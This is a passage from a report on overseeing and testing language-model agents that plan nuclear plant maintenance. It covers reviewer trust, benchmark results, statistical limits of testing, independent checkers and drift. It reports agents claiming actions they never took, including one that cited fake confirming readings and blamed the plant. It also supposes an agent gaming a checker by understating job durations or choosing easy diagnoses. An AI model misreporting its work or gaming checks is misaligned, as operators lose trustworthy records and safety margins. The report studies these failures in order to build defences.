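The three regulators ask when people should step in, how control passes between a person and the AI, and how much the person must know about the system. They also ask how people monitor the AI's performance and how the AI monitors itself, and they suggest that alarms may be necessary when that performance becomes questionable.

Suppose pump B fails while mechanics have pump A open, and the agent's revised plan looks wrong. A planner who takes over must know which work orders the agent has already issued and which parts it has reserved. The agent must also stop revising the schedule, so that it doesn't create a second, competing plan. Before it resumes, someone must enter every change the planner agreed by phone, or the agent's next plan will rely on wrong information about the plant.

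The regulators want training programmes to cover how to identify AI failures, intervene and restore the AI afterwards. The training also has to keep up with changes in the AI. According to Stein, training reduces pilots' automation bias more when they experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them. A plant could likewise give trainee planners a faulty agent and see how long they take to notice.

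A little general knowledge of AI could make reviewers rely too much on the agent. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment that used national security scenarios with 9,000 people in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make planners trust the agent more without helping them find its mistakes.

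Planners may also fail to adjust their trust when the agent's accuracy changes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which people's trust did not follow changes in the automation's reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their results. A planner who gets feedback months later would have even less to alert them to drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the plant or its data change.

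The regulators don't specify the minimum qualifications that staff who work with AI should keep. One possible standard is that only people who could produce an acceptable schedule on their own may approve an agent's schedule. This would be expensive because the plant would have to keep training planners in work they seldom do.

### People make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can reply that the right comparison is with today's process. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE*, the laboratory developed a tool for screening condition reports partly because human screening needed to be more consistent. A developer of another such tool told Reuters Events that in tests "the machine outperformed the human every time", though the developer has an interest in that result. Medicine has better evidence that an aid can help. In a randomised trial that Stein cites, help from the language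 model GPT-4 raised clinicians' accuracy on a chest pain case from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

By the earlier calculation, unaided people who rank 1% of reports too low would also make 330 errors a year. An agent with good reviewers would cut that to 66, and an agent whose reviewers catch only half its errors would cut it to 165. The agent with good reviewers would do worse than unaided people only if those people ranked fewer than 0.2% of reports too low. Plants would need to know their staff's unaided error rate to make this comparison.

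The pattern of errors also matters. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they started from machine suggestions than when they worked alone. Sixty-six errors that all concern the same type of valve could be more dangerous than 330 scattered ones, because they could disable both trains of a safety system.

A controlled experiment could answer much of this question. Researchers would give the same reports and equipment histories to qualified planners, randomly assigned to work alone, review the agent's answers, or make their own judgments before seeing those answers. The agent would also do the work alone. A separate panel would determine the right answers from later tests and what mechanics found when they opened the equipment. The researchers would count the errors that matter to safety and check whether the same error affected redundant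 equipment. The experiment should run for months, with errors as rare as they would be in service.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating language models in nuclear plants. The framework includes comparative studies with human participants and periodic audits of how people use a model once it is in service. It helps developers choose types of evaluation but leaves the detailed methods to later guidance.

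The main obstacle to such an experiment is its size. To reliably distinguish reviewers who catch 80% of errors from those who catch 70%, researchers would need about 290 errors in each group. At a 1% error rate, that means about 29,000 reports per group, so several plants would have to take part. Planting extra errors would shorten the experiment, but more frequent errors would change how attentive reviewers are, which is what the researchers want to measure.

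## How well do the models perform, and what can testing prove?

A plant depends less on reviewers to catch a maintenance agent's mistakes when the agent makes fewer of them. No public error rate is known for an agent that plans nuclear maintenance. The closest evidence comes from models that diagnose nuclear equipment and from language-model agents that diagnose or schedule work in other industries.

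### The NRC's recirculation pump study

NRC staff built and tested a diagnostic system for recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps*. All their data came from a full-scope training simulator.

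The system first uses an anomaly detector to check whether something is wrong, then a classifier to identify the fault. Both use the same seven measurements, taken every second: reactor power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer values and then tries to reconstruct it. The staff trained it on about four hours of normal operation at full power, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

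The staff trained the classifier on six faults: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each of the two pumps. They simulated each fault at 500 severities, from 0.1% to 50%. The classifier always outputs one of the six faults, even when the pumps are healthy, so the detector must first screen out normal operation.

On its own, the classifier was 99.92% accurate on a random tenth of the simulated runs, which the staff had set aside for testing. This was a fairly easy test, because for a test run at 10.1% severity, the training set would usually include very similar runs at 10.0% and 10.2%.

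The main test used the detector and classifier together on 27 separate hour-long simulated runs, with faults that began 10 to 30 minutes in. The detector found the fault in every run, and the classifier identified each one correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds.

The staff had to raise the alarm threshold to get this result. They first set it at the largest reconstruction error in the training data, but random variation in healthy readings could still set off the alarm, so they doubled it. This made false alarms less likely, but it also made small faults easier to miss because they produce small errors. The simulated faults still crossed the new threshold, including those at 0.1% severity, but a real plant has noisier data. If the staff chose the doubled threshold after seeing the same 27 runs, the perfect score slightly overstates the model's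 performance.

The study gives no false-alarm rate. The 27 runs included about eight and a half hours of normal operation in total before the faults began. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could be as high as about eight a day, by the statistical reasoning explained below.

### A seventh fault, and faults that grow slowly

The staff then added a seventh fault, a leaking tube in a heat exchanger, and trained a new classifier on all seven faults using the same seven measurements. It performed worse than the first, and the extra fault interfered with its training on the original six. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation.

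Lowering the alarm threshold would not have solved this, because the leak left too little trace in the chosen measurements. An agent relying on this detector would classify the machine as healthy and plan no work. Villarreal and colleagues warn that monitoring with insufficient data could lead to unneeded repairs or missed ones. They conclude that developers need to know which faults are possible before choosing what to measure. This is good advice, but developers can't apply it to faults they haven't anticipated.

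The simulated faults also appeared instantly, whether a seal failure was 0.1% or 50%, whereas Pump A's bearing wears over months. The staff tried detectors that examined 10, 15 or 20 seconds of data at a time, and a worn bearing's readings look steady even over 20 seconds. The detectors would pick up the wear only when the readings had moved well outside their range in the four hours of training data. Ordinary changes, such as the gradual loss of power before refuelling, could also move the readings.

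The classifier has a similar problem because it learned from runs in which readings jumped after five seconds, and slow wear produces no such jump. The staff say it is uncertain how the classifier would respond to faults that develop more slowly.

Two further differences matter for pump A. The seven measurements did not include vibration, the usual sign of a worn bearing. Recirculation pumps run continuously, while a standby pump produces useful readings only during its tests.

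The study therefore shows that this design can recognise sudden faults of known types in clean data. The staff acknowledge that neither model has been trained or tested on data from a real plant.

### Digital twins for a reactor not yet built

GE Research led a larger project on predictive maintenance, with partners including Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the utility Constellation. The project's reference design was the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, but none existed to supply data. The project's final report, *PMDT* (Goldfarb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), describes "health twins", models that estimate the condition of a particular piece of equipment.

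The team set two levels of performance targets. At the higher level, a basic health twin had to catch at least 88% of faults and raise false alarms in at most 2% of healthy cases. For twins with "humble AI", the targets were 99% and 0.5%. Humble AI is the team's term for software that checks whether the model is competent to assess a particular case and refers doubtful cases to an expert.

The twins easily met the higher-level target for catching faults. Keeping false alarms low was harder in realistic conditions, which the team says matches experience in other industries. Most of the detailed results are in earlier quarterly reports rather than the final report.

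When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a plant runs 10,000 equipment checks, and 50 of them involve a real fault. A twin that just meets the basic target catches 44 faults, misses 6 and raises 199 false alarms. One that meets the stricter target catches about 50 faults and raises about 50 false alarms, so about half of its alarms are false. An agent that ordered an overhaul after every alarm would order many unnecessary ones.

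The team calculated its targets from maintenance costs, so the targets are a poor guide to what standby equipment needs. A hidden fault in a standby pump may cost almost nothing until there is an accident.

Some of the twins did use data from operating nuclear plants. One gave early warning of high bearing vibration in feedwater pumps, which return water to the reactor. This is the closest published parallel to the pump A example, although feedwater pumps run continuously too. Another project model, which detected sensors drifting out of calibration, used both plant and test-rig data. The twins for control rod drives and condenser fouling relied on simulators. The team checked each twin's results using expert review, maintenance history or plant staff who knew the equipment. The team says full validation will need data from a real BWRX-300.

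The project also tested a tool for maintenance scheduling. Because the team lacked details of the BWRX-300, they used a model of a generic high-pressure injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an accident. The model included more than 130 maintenance activities. Goldfarb and colleagues report that the tool could save significant labour. They did not consider the effect on outage length or staffing needs, and they report no measure of the new schedule's effect on the system's reliability.

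A third part of the project was meant to recommend maintenance actions from past records, but the team could not get the Constellation records it had planned to use. It used text from gas and steam plants instead, and struggled to evaluate the recommendations because nobody had compiled a reliable set of correct answers. Anyone testing a nuclear maintenance agent will need both plant maintenance records and a reliable set of answers to check its recommendations against.

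### How well do language-model agents do?

The agents in published maintenance tests complete most diagnostic tasks, but they fail often enough that someone would have to check their work.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 tasks based on four chillers and two air-handling units at a real data centre. The agents could consult sensor readings, lists of known failure modes and 11 years of work orders. In one task, an agent must forecast a chiller's energy use for a week, but the chiller was switched off beforehand, so the correct answer is that the data are insufficient.

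The best of seven models, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, but only 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance. The difference matters because maintenance planners commit to work weeks ahead. Two smaller models each answered 18 of 22 questions about failure modes but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks.

Some agents also claimed to have done more than they had. Patel and colleagues found 122 such cases in about 881 recorded attempts. A planner could catch a wrong repair date by reading the schedule, but would have to search the records to discover that the agent never checked a pump it claimed to have checked.

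The results varied greatly with the equipment. A domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct on a separate set of tasks from a system in live use. Agents completed 26.7% of the tasks about compressor faults in metro trains. An average over several kinds of equipment would hide this difference.

More recent models do better. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks that included predicting the remaining life of equipment, identifying faults and weighing the cost of maintenance. The equipment included aircraft engines, bearings, motors and batteries, but no pumps. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in its Claude Code software, completed 80.8% of the tasks. Without the specialised diagnostic tools, it completed 25%. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order.

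Agents also did worse on unfamiliar equipment, completing 42.7% of tasks when they had to transfer from bearing diagnosis to motor diagnosis, compared with 84.1% on familiar kinds of equipment. A licensee should not assume that good results on pumps apply to diesel generators.

Li and colleagues say that industrial studies typically treat about 85% accuracy as a precondition for unsupervised operation. That would be a strange standard for a nuclear plant, because an agent that ranked 6,000 condition reports a year would get 900 wrong.

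In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) gave language models sensor data directly. The models did best with summary statistics, and often struggled to adjust their predictions when faults recurred. That weakness matters for a maintenance agent, which would see the same faults recur for decades.

### Can language models build a valid schedule?

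Maintenance schedules have strict constraints, such as having enough mechanics and never opening both standby pumps at once. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,132 standard scheduling problems written in ordinary language, including factory jobs, nurse rosters and projects with limited resources. None of the problems came from a nuclear plant. A schedule counted as feasible only if it broke no hard constraint.

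The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of the problems, and the next best for 29.5%. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the factory problems but only 22% of the projects in which activities must wait for certain others and share limited resources, the type that most resembles a refuelling outage. It solved 4% of the hardest of those projects.

When Sharma and Sharma rewrote the same problems in several ways, shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect. An agent might therefore handle pump B's outage correctly when it is listed first but overlook it when it is listed last.

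These results probably understate what a well-designed agent could do, because the test barred the models from using scheduling software. In practice, an agent would pass the constraints to a conventional solver. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes a related approach that uses a formal language for scheduling problems and an independent verifier to check each schedule against the original constraints. A solver removes most of the arithmetic errors, but if the agent leaves out the rule about the two pumps, the solver's schedule can satisfy every constraint it was given and still break that rule.

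The table shows where the data in each test came from.

| Test | Source of data | Any nuclear plant data? |
|---|---|---|
| Villarreal and colleagues, recirculation pumps | Reactor simulator | No |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, feedwater pumps | Operating boiling water reactors | Yes |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, sensor calibration | Test rig and plant | Yes, in part |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, control rod drives and condenser | Simulators | No |
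| Goldfarb and colleagues, scheduling | Model of a generic injection system | No |
| Patel and colleagues, main test | Real data-centre cooling equipment | No |
| Li and colleagues | Public datasets on engines, bearings, motors and batteries | No |
| Sharma and Sharma | Standard scheduling problems | No |

Both models with nuclear plant data are diagnostic. None of the agents that chose or scheduled work used such data.

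Other industries offer little experience to fill this gap. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and found deployment-oriented evidence in only 9.1% of them. Planning and scheduling were less common purposes than helping users or monitoring equipment. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes industrial applications as at an early stage, and warns that unverified decisions could damage equipment.

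### What would 27 successes prove?

A perfect test score doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. If a model is wrong with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a run of successes became a 1 in 20 event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, 27 successes in 27 cases rule out only error rates above 10.5%. A model that is wrong about once in every ten cases would still pass all 27 about 5% of the time.

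A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of error-free cases, which is accurate enough once there are more than about 30.

| Cases with no error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If the model makes one error, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

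The 10.5% limit on the error rate of the NRC's pump models assumes that the tests were a random sample of the real faults the models will face. But the staff chose the faults, their severities and their starting times, and ran them all on one simulator. The 27 successes therefore set no statistical limit on the error rate at a real plant, which could be higher than 10.5%. For example, the detector will probably miss every heat exchanger leak.

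An error rate of 1 in 1,000 can also be too high. At that rate, an agent that handles 33,000 condition reports a year would make about 33 errors. The overall rate doesn't show how many of those errors concern important equipment, and neither does the 99.95% accuracy claimed for Nuclearn's tools. A licensee would need separate tests for the mistakes that matter most, each with enough cases.

Those cases are rare. If 100 of 38,000 condition reports describe real failures of important equipment, as in an earlier example, one plant producing 40 reports a day would need more than 75 years to collect 3,000 such failures. Fifty plants could collect them in about a year and a half, so pooling records from the whole fleet is very attractive.

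### Why fleet records are not independent cases

Pooled records contain many versions of the same case. A leaking valve may lead to five condition reports before anyone repairs it. Plants share maintenance guidance and learn from each other's events, and several may use the same model of pump. Staff at one plant also tend to describe faults in the same words. If the agent interprets one of these reports correctly, it will probably interpret the others correctly too, so each additional report provides less evidence.

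Statisticians can estimate the loss with an effective sample size. If each plant contributes m cases, and ρ measures how similar the agent's results are within a plant, then

effective cases ≈ total cases / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 30 plants contribute 100 cases each and ρ, the correlation between results from the same plant, is 0.1, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. A test with no errors would then support an error rate below roughly 1.1%, a limit eleven times higher than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would support. The value of ρ here is only illustrative. It can't be estimated from a test with no errors, because the results don't vary within or between plants.

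The formula accounts for similarity within each plant but not between plants. If all 30 use the same pump design, a fault that the agent can't recognise could affect them all. Testers can reduce the problem by counting each physical fault once and keeping some plants and equipment designs entirely out of the agent's training data. They should also check whether the vendor trained the agent on the test records, because it may then be repeating answers it has already seen.

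If the vendor updates the agent, the new version might fix some errors and introduce others, so 3,000 successes by the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. Even if the agent stays the same, the plant will change, so the licensee must watch for drift while the agent is in service.

### Replaying past schedules

No single test can show that a planning agent is safe, but a licensee could put it through four stages of testing, beginning with those that can't affect the plant. The licensee should freeze the agent's version and write down the pass criteria before the first stage. Otherwise the licensee would be tempted to adjust a threshold until the agent passes.

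The first stage is to replay past decisions. Testers give the agent the plant's records as they stood on a certain date and ask it to plan the work. The records must exclude everything staff learned later, including corrections to old entries. For example, the agent needs no skill to recommend a new bearing if "bearing found worn" is already written in a work order.

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an evaluation in which one agent assesses equipment without seeing the human analyst's note, and a separate agent then compares the assessment with the note. The human answer would be a weaker standard in maintenance planning, because past planners also made mistakes. Testers should compare the agent's plan with the old schedule, the technical specifications, and what mechanics found when they opened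 the equipment.

Replay requires few resources and can expose many errors, such as overlooking a defect that was already in the records, scheduling work on both pumps at once or missing a compulsory test. An agent that fails in replay needs no further testing until its developers have fixed it.

Testing an agent on past maintenance records can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed a different plan. Suppose the planners replaced pump A's bearing in March 2022, and the agent would have waited until December. The pump ran well for the rest of that year with the new bearing, but nobody knows whether the old one would have lasted. Similarly, if the agent would have overhauled a pump that the planners left alone, nobody can tell from the records whether the mechanics would have reassembled it correctly.

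High agreement with past planners can be misleading. If the agent matches 1,900 of 2,000 past decisions, using it would have changed what was done at the plant only in the other 100 cases, and replay can't show how the agent's choices in those cases would have turned out.

The problem gets worse with each step. If the agent had postponed the bearing replacement, the storeroom would have had a spare bearing, mechanics would have been free in March, and the vibration readings in June would have been different. The records contain none of this, so testers can score one decision but must then return the agent to the real history before the next. Replay therefore can't properly test how the agent's early mistakes affect its later decisions.

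Some records can narrow the uncertainty. If mechanics measured the wear on the old bearing in March, engineers could estimate how much longer it would have lasted. Plants also sometimes postpone repairs because a part arrives late, and those cases show what happens to the equipment in the meantime. Those cases are not a fair sample, though, because staff would have tried hardest to find parts for the pumps in the worst condition.

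### Seeded faults, simulators and shadow running

In the second stage, testers put known faults into copies of the plant's records and check whether the agent responds correctly. They could add a slow rise in pump A's vibration over six months, or readings from a faulty sensor that make a healthy pump look worn. In some cases the right response should be to ask for an inspection because the data are insufficient, as with the chiller that was switched off.

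People who did not develop the agent should choose the faults and include types its developers did not expect. The heat exchanger leak was one such fault in the NRC study, and it revealed more about the models' limits than the 27 successes did. Testers should also present each case several times, varying the wording and the order of constraints. These repetitions measure consistency and shouldn't count as independent cases.

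Seeding test data with artificial faults provides many examples of rare faults, which are scarce in real records. But testers can seed only the faults they can imagine, and an artificial fault may be easier to recognise than a real one. For example, an artificial fault may appear as a smooth rise in vibration, while real data may have missing readings and a change of sensor halfway through.

In simulator trials, the third stage, the agent's plans affect what happens to the simulated equipment. The equipment wears, fails at random and needs parts that may arrive late, so the agent must revise its schedule during the trial. Unlike replay, a simulator lets testers run the agent's plan and a human plan through the same failures and compare how often both pumps are unavailable. Testers can also create rare emergencies, such as pump B failing while mechanics have pump A open.

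Running 3,000 simulated trials is easy, but they only sample the simulator's behaviour. If its designers assumed that a noisy bearing always lasts at least a year, postponing the replacement by nine months will look safe in every trial. Testers should therefore vary the assumptions about wear, test quality and human error, and reject a plan that is safe only under the favourable ones. They would still need data from real equipment to determine which assumptions are realistic.

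In the last stage, often called shadow running, the agent receives live plant data and produces schedules, but the plant follows the schedule made by human planners. The agent's computer account should be able to read records but not change them. The planners should finish their schedule before they see the agent's. A panel could then judge the differences without knowing which schedule came from the agent.

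Shadow running exposes problems that don't appear in prepared data, such as late entries, broken data links and work agreed by phone. It should cover at least one full refuelling cycle, since outage planning differs from planning during normal operation. Even then, it will include few serious cases. At the rates assumed above, one plant would have about 38 real failures of important equipment in a year. If the agent missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 7.6%.

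Like replay, shadow running can't show what would have happened where the agent's schedule differs from the plant's, because nobody carries out the agent's schedule. Engineers can reduce this gap by inspecting equipment that the agent would have treated differently. For example, if mechanics remove pump A's bearing in March but the agent would have left it in place until December, engineers can examine the bearing and estimate whether it would have lasted.

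## What limits and fallbacks can contain a faulty agent?

A licensee that can't establish how often its maintenance agent is wrong can still limit the effect of its errors on the plant. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lean towards this approach. They consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance, so confidence may have to come from the conventional systems around the AI and the way they connect to it. They suggest keeping those systems as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse how they fail.

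### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers often try to make the AI itself safe when they could more easily make its use safe. In one of their examples, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control, while a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI misjudges a distance, the separate system intervenes, so the AI's mistakes make the car less reliable but not much less safe.

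For equipment with no separate safety system, they propose a monitor that watches the equipment and hands control back to the old control logic before anything dangerous happens. The designer then has to support three claims:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over in time.
- The old logic can keep the equipment safe once it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old logic from doing so.

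Winther and Fredriksen write about the physical control of machines, and the first claim is hard to apply to maintenance. A monitor can read the level in a chemical tank directly, but no instrument measures how long pump A's worn bearing would last in an accident. A monitor can therefore check the agent's plan and the records, but it can only partly check the pump's condition.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for the PSAM conference on probabilistic safety assessment, Bye (2026) argues that people can safely use an AI that is not itself safe if its designers confine it to known inputs and outputs and guard against the consequences of its failure. The safety claim can then rest on traditional systems. Bye expects oversight to be easier in maintenance than in the control room because engineers have more time to analyse the output. He also warns that maintenance can leave latent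 failures in the plant, and asks what criteria would show that a system is confined.

The paper reports no experiment and leaves that last question open. A maintenance agent is a difficult case because, even with no connection to the plant's controls, it can issue work orders that send mechanics to open safety-related pumps.

In *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reports examples of weak risk management in companies' use of AI. It says its requirements for safety barriers also apply to AI.

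### What can the agent read and change?

The three regulators suggest that conventional software should limit what goes into and comes out of the AI. If every output the software lets through is safe, a faulty AI is less likely to do harm. For the pump A agent, the licensee could accept only a structured proposal with an equipment number, a job from an approved list, a start time and a duration. The agent could then propose a new bearing but not rewrite a test procedure or close a condition report. The software could also reject inputs such as a vibration reading that is physically impossible or three months old.

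Fixed limits on output work less well for a maintenance-planning agent than for a controller. An engineer can often state a safe range for a valve position. But whether it is safe to replace a bearing in week 12 depends on the bearing's condition, so no fixed range of dates is safe in every case.

Isolation prevents the agent from reaching the plant's controls directly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies cover this in their guidance on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that language models are typically on the business network and may work on data exported from the plant. A one-way link would send pump readings to the agent and let nothing back into the plant's systems. The agent's computer account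 should let it submit proposals but not change plant records or the checker's rules.

The regulators also see benefits in modular design. One module could diagnose the pump, a second choose the job and a third find a date, each with its own tests and log. If the agent wrongly postpones a repair, engineers can see whether it misread the vibration or misjudged the urgency, and can switch off only the faulty module. But a working scheduling module will still schedule the wrong job if the diagnosis is wrong. Reusing a module elsewhere is also risky. The regulators give the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building and then moved to a room of safety-related equipment, where conditions may differ from those it was trained on.

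### One schedule through the independent checker

Suppose the agent proposes the following plan, and the independent checker tests it before anyone can act on it. Pump A goes out of service at 06:00 on Monday for 76 hours to get a new bearing and a motor inspection. Pump B's diesel generator goes out of service on Tuesday for 24 hours. Pump B's periodic test, which is due by Wednesday, moves to the following Monday.

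| Check | What the checker compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | 76 hours of work with the 72-hour limit | Reject |
| Redundant trains | Work on pump A with work on pump B | Pass |
| Overdue tests | The new date of pump B's test with its last permitted date | Reject |
| Outage risk | Risk from each combination of outages with a limit of 1 in a million | Reject, at about 1.3 in a million |
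| Staff and parts | The job's needs with rosters, qualifications and stock | Reject, because another job has reserved the bearing |

The redundant-train check misses a real conflict because whoever wrote it considered the two pumps but forgot their power supplies. The outage-risk check catches the conflict, using the core damage frequencies from the earlier example. Overlapping checks are useful because the people who write rules also make mistakes.

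The checker returns its reasons, and the agent revises the plan. Pump B's test stays on Wednesday. Pump A's outage moves to the following week, when a new bearing arrives, and takes 50 hours without the motor inspection. The diesel work moves to a later week, and the plan now passes every check.

The result depends on where the checker gets its facts. If it relies on the agent's estimate of how long the work will take, an agent could get the original plan past the first check by writing 70 hours instead of 76. The checker should compare the estimate with the time that similar jobs have taken. It should also read equipment status from the control room's records and keep its own list of compulsory work, so that it can find a test the agent has left out. Human reviewers tend to miss this kind of error.

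Suppose the agent instead wrongly blames the vibration on a loose coupling between the pump and its motor, and schedules six hours to tighten the coupling. This plan passes every check, and more easily than the right repair would, because it is shorter, adds less risk and needs no scarce part. The pump goes back into service with the worn bearing. If the agent's developers reward it for getting plans approved, they may push it towards diagnoses that need little work.

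A rule about symptoms could catch some misdiagnoses. For example, if vibration rises in three tests in a row, the checker could require mechanics to inspect the bearing within 30 days, whatever the agent's diagnosis. This would cause some needless inspections when the agent was right. Winther and Fredriksen describe the same drawback in control systems, where a monitor discards any output it classifies as unacceptable, even one that is better than the conventional answer.

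| Mistake by the agent | Does the checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| Exceeds a time limit, or leaves out a compulsory test | Yes, if its rules and dates are correct |
| Takes out two items that back each other up | Yes, if a rule or the PRA links them |
| Postpones an optional overhaul too long | Only if engineers have set a maximum interval |
| Plans the same faulty repair on both pumps | Only if a rule separates the two jobs and requires a check between them |
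| Misdiagnoses the fault and proposes a permitted job | No, unless a rule about symptoms applies |

These gaps limit how much a better checker can help. Suppose the agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year, of which 70 break a rule and 30 produce plans that are permitted but wrong. A checker that catches 95% of the rule-breaking plans leaves about 34 mistakes, and a perfect checker would still leave 30. Nobody has published the real proportions for nuclear maintenance, but a licensee could estimate them by running its checker on the plans from replay tests.

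### Two trials of agents behind a checker

Two 2026 studies tested language-model agents whose actions were checked by conventional software before being carried out. Both studies had agents control equipment outside the nuclear industry, so they are better evidence about software checks than about maintenance planning.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used agents to keep simulated process equipment running after a fault. One language-model agent chose a recovery path and another turned it into commands. A simulator then ran the commands, and fixed rules checked the result against safety limits. If a proposal failed, the agents received the reasons and tried again. If they ran out of attempts, a safety fallback took over.

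The team tested two small OpenAI models on a mixing unit with five types of fault and a chemical reactor with three, running each fault ten times per model. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from all 50 faults in the mixing unit and 28 of 30 in the reactor. GPT-4o-mini, the older model, recovered from 41 and 23, respectively. The average run took less than a minute, which would be fast enough for almost any maintenance decision.

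Second attempts helped with only some errors. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found a safe answer in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini found one in only four runs, each time on its first attempt. In the other six, it kept making proposals that didn't solve the problem. For pump A, a checker's feedback could help an agent fix a date that breaks a rule, but it probably wouldn't help an agent that has misunderstood the fault.

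The experiment did not test misdiagnosis, because the agents received the type and location of the fault. Vyas and colleagues warn that their checks can't compensate when the agents don't know where the fault is, and that the simulator can't test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. In the mixing unit, neither model left out a required command, and all the wrong commands were extra ones, such as starting a degraded pump. The agents had an explicit list of the equipment each step needed, which is an argument for giving a maintenance agent an explicit list of required jobs.

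At a South Korean research institute, Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested an agent on an air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In 14 live runs, they asked the agent to bring either the humidity or the temperature into a target band by changing settings. Every command went through a safety layer, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the new value was within range, and whether a person had recently made a change. The layer also limited the size of each step and the total change. It then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command.

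The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The layer refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 because they named a setting that the run did not allow and 9 because they exceeded the limit on total change. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting they could change, so the agents had to learn it from the refusals, and the refusal rate of 41% is therefore not an error rate. But without the layer, the refused commands would have reached the controller. The limit on total change is relevant to maintenance because small postponements can add up to a long one.

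The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, they reported changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours while it reported five changes and cited readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it noticed that the setting had not moved, it blamed the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, should serve as the record of what happened. A workweek manager should likewise check the database to confirm that a bearing is reserved or a test is scheduled.

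### Drift and model updates

A checker's rules don't show whether the agent is getting worse. The three regulators distinguish two causes of lost accuracy. In data drift, the plant's current data no longer resemble the data used for training. If technicians fit a new sensor that reads 10% higher, a healthy pump will look worn. In model drift, the relationship the model learned has changed. If mechanics switch to a new lubricant, the same vibration may now mean a different amount of wear.

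Software can detect the new sensor within days by comparing recent readings with older ones. The effect of the lubricant is much harder to detect because the readings may look normal, so engineers have to compare the agent's diagnoses with what mechanics find inside the equipment.

Suppose mechanics open 50 machines a month and the agent has usually misdiagnosed two of them, or 4%. Engineers set an alarm to go off at six or more misdiagnoses in a month. At the usual error rate, this would happen by chance about once in six years. If drift doubles the error rate to 8%, the alarm has about a 21% chance of going off each month, so engineers will wait nearly five months for it on average. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

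The comparison also covers only machines that somebody opens, so it misses cases where the agent wrongly marks a pump as needing no work. The licensee could correct for this by inspecting a few randomly chosen machines that the agent has marked as healthy.

After a change to the plant, someone has to make sure that the agent takes it into account. In a separate test, Joo and Kim gave agents records of past incidents to diagnose and a tool for searching the plant's operating journal. The agents used the tool in only 4 of 80 trials, although they made good use of the journal's lessons when these were already in their instructions. A note in the maintenance history about the new lubricant may therefore have no effect on the agent's diagnoses.

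Retraining can restore accuracy, but the regulators warn that it can also introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its new data. Changing the model version can also make a large difference. The newer of the two OpenAI models did far better with the stuck cooling valve. When deposits built up on the reactor's cooling surface, the newer model recovered in eight runs out of ten and the older model in nine, a difference that could easily be chance.

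The licensee should control when an update to the agent's model takes effect. This is easier if the licensee runs a copy of the model on its own computers than if it uses a hosted service, which the vendor may change at any time. Before each update, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same past records and examine every decision that differs, starting with those about safety-related equipment.

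### Corrupted records and attacks

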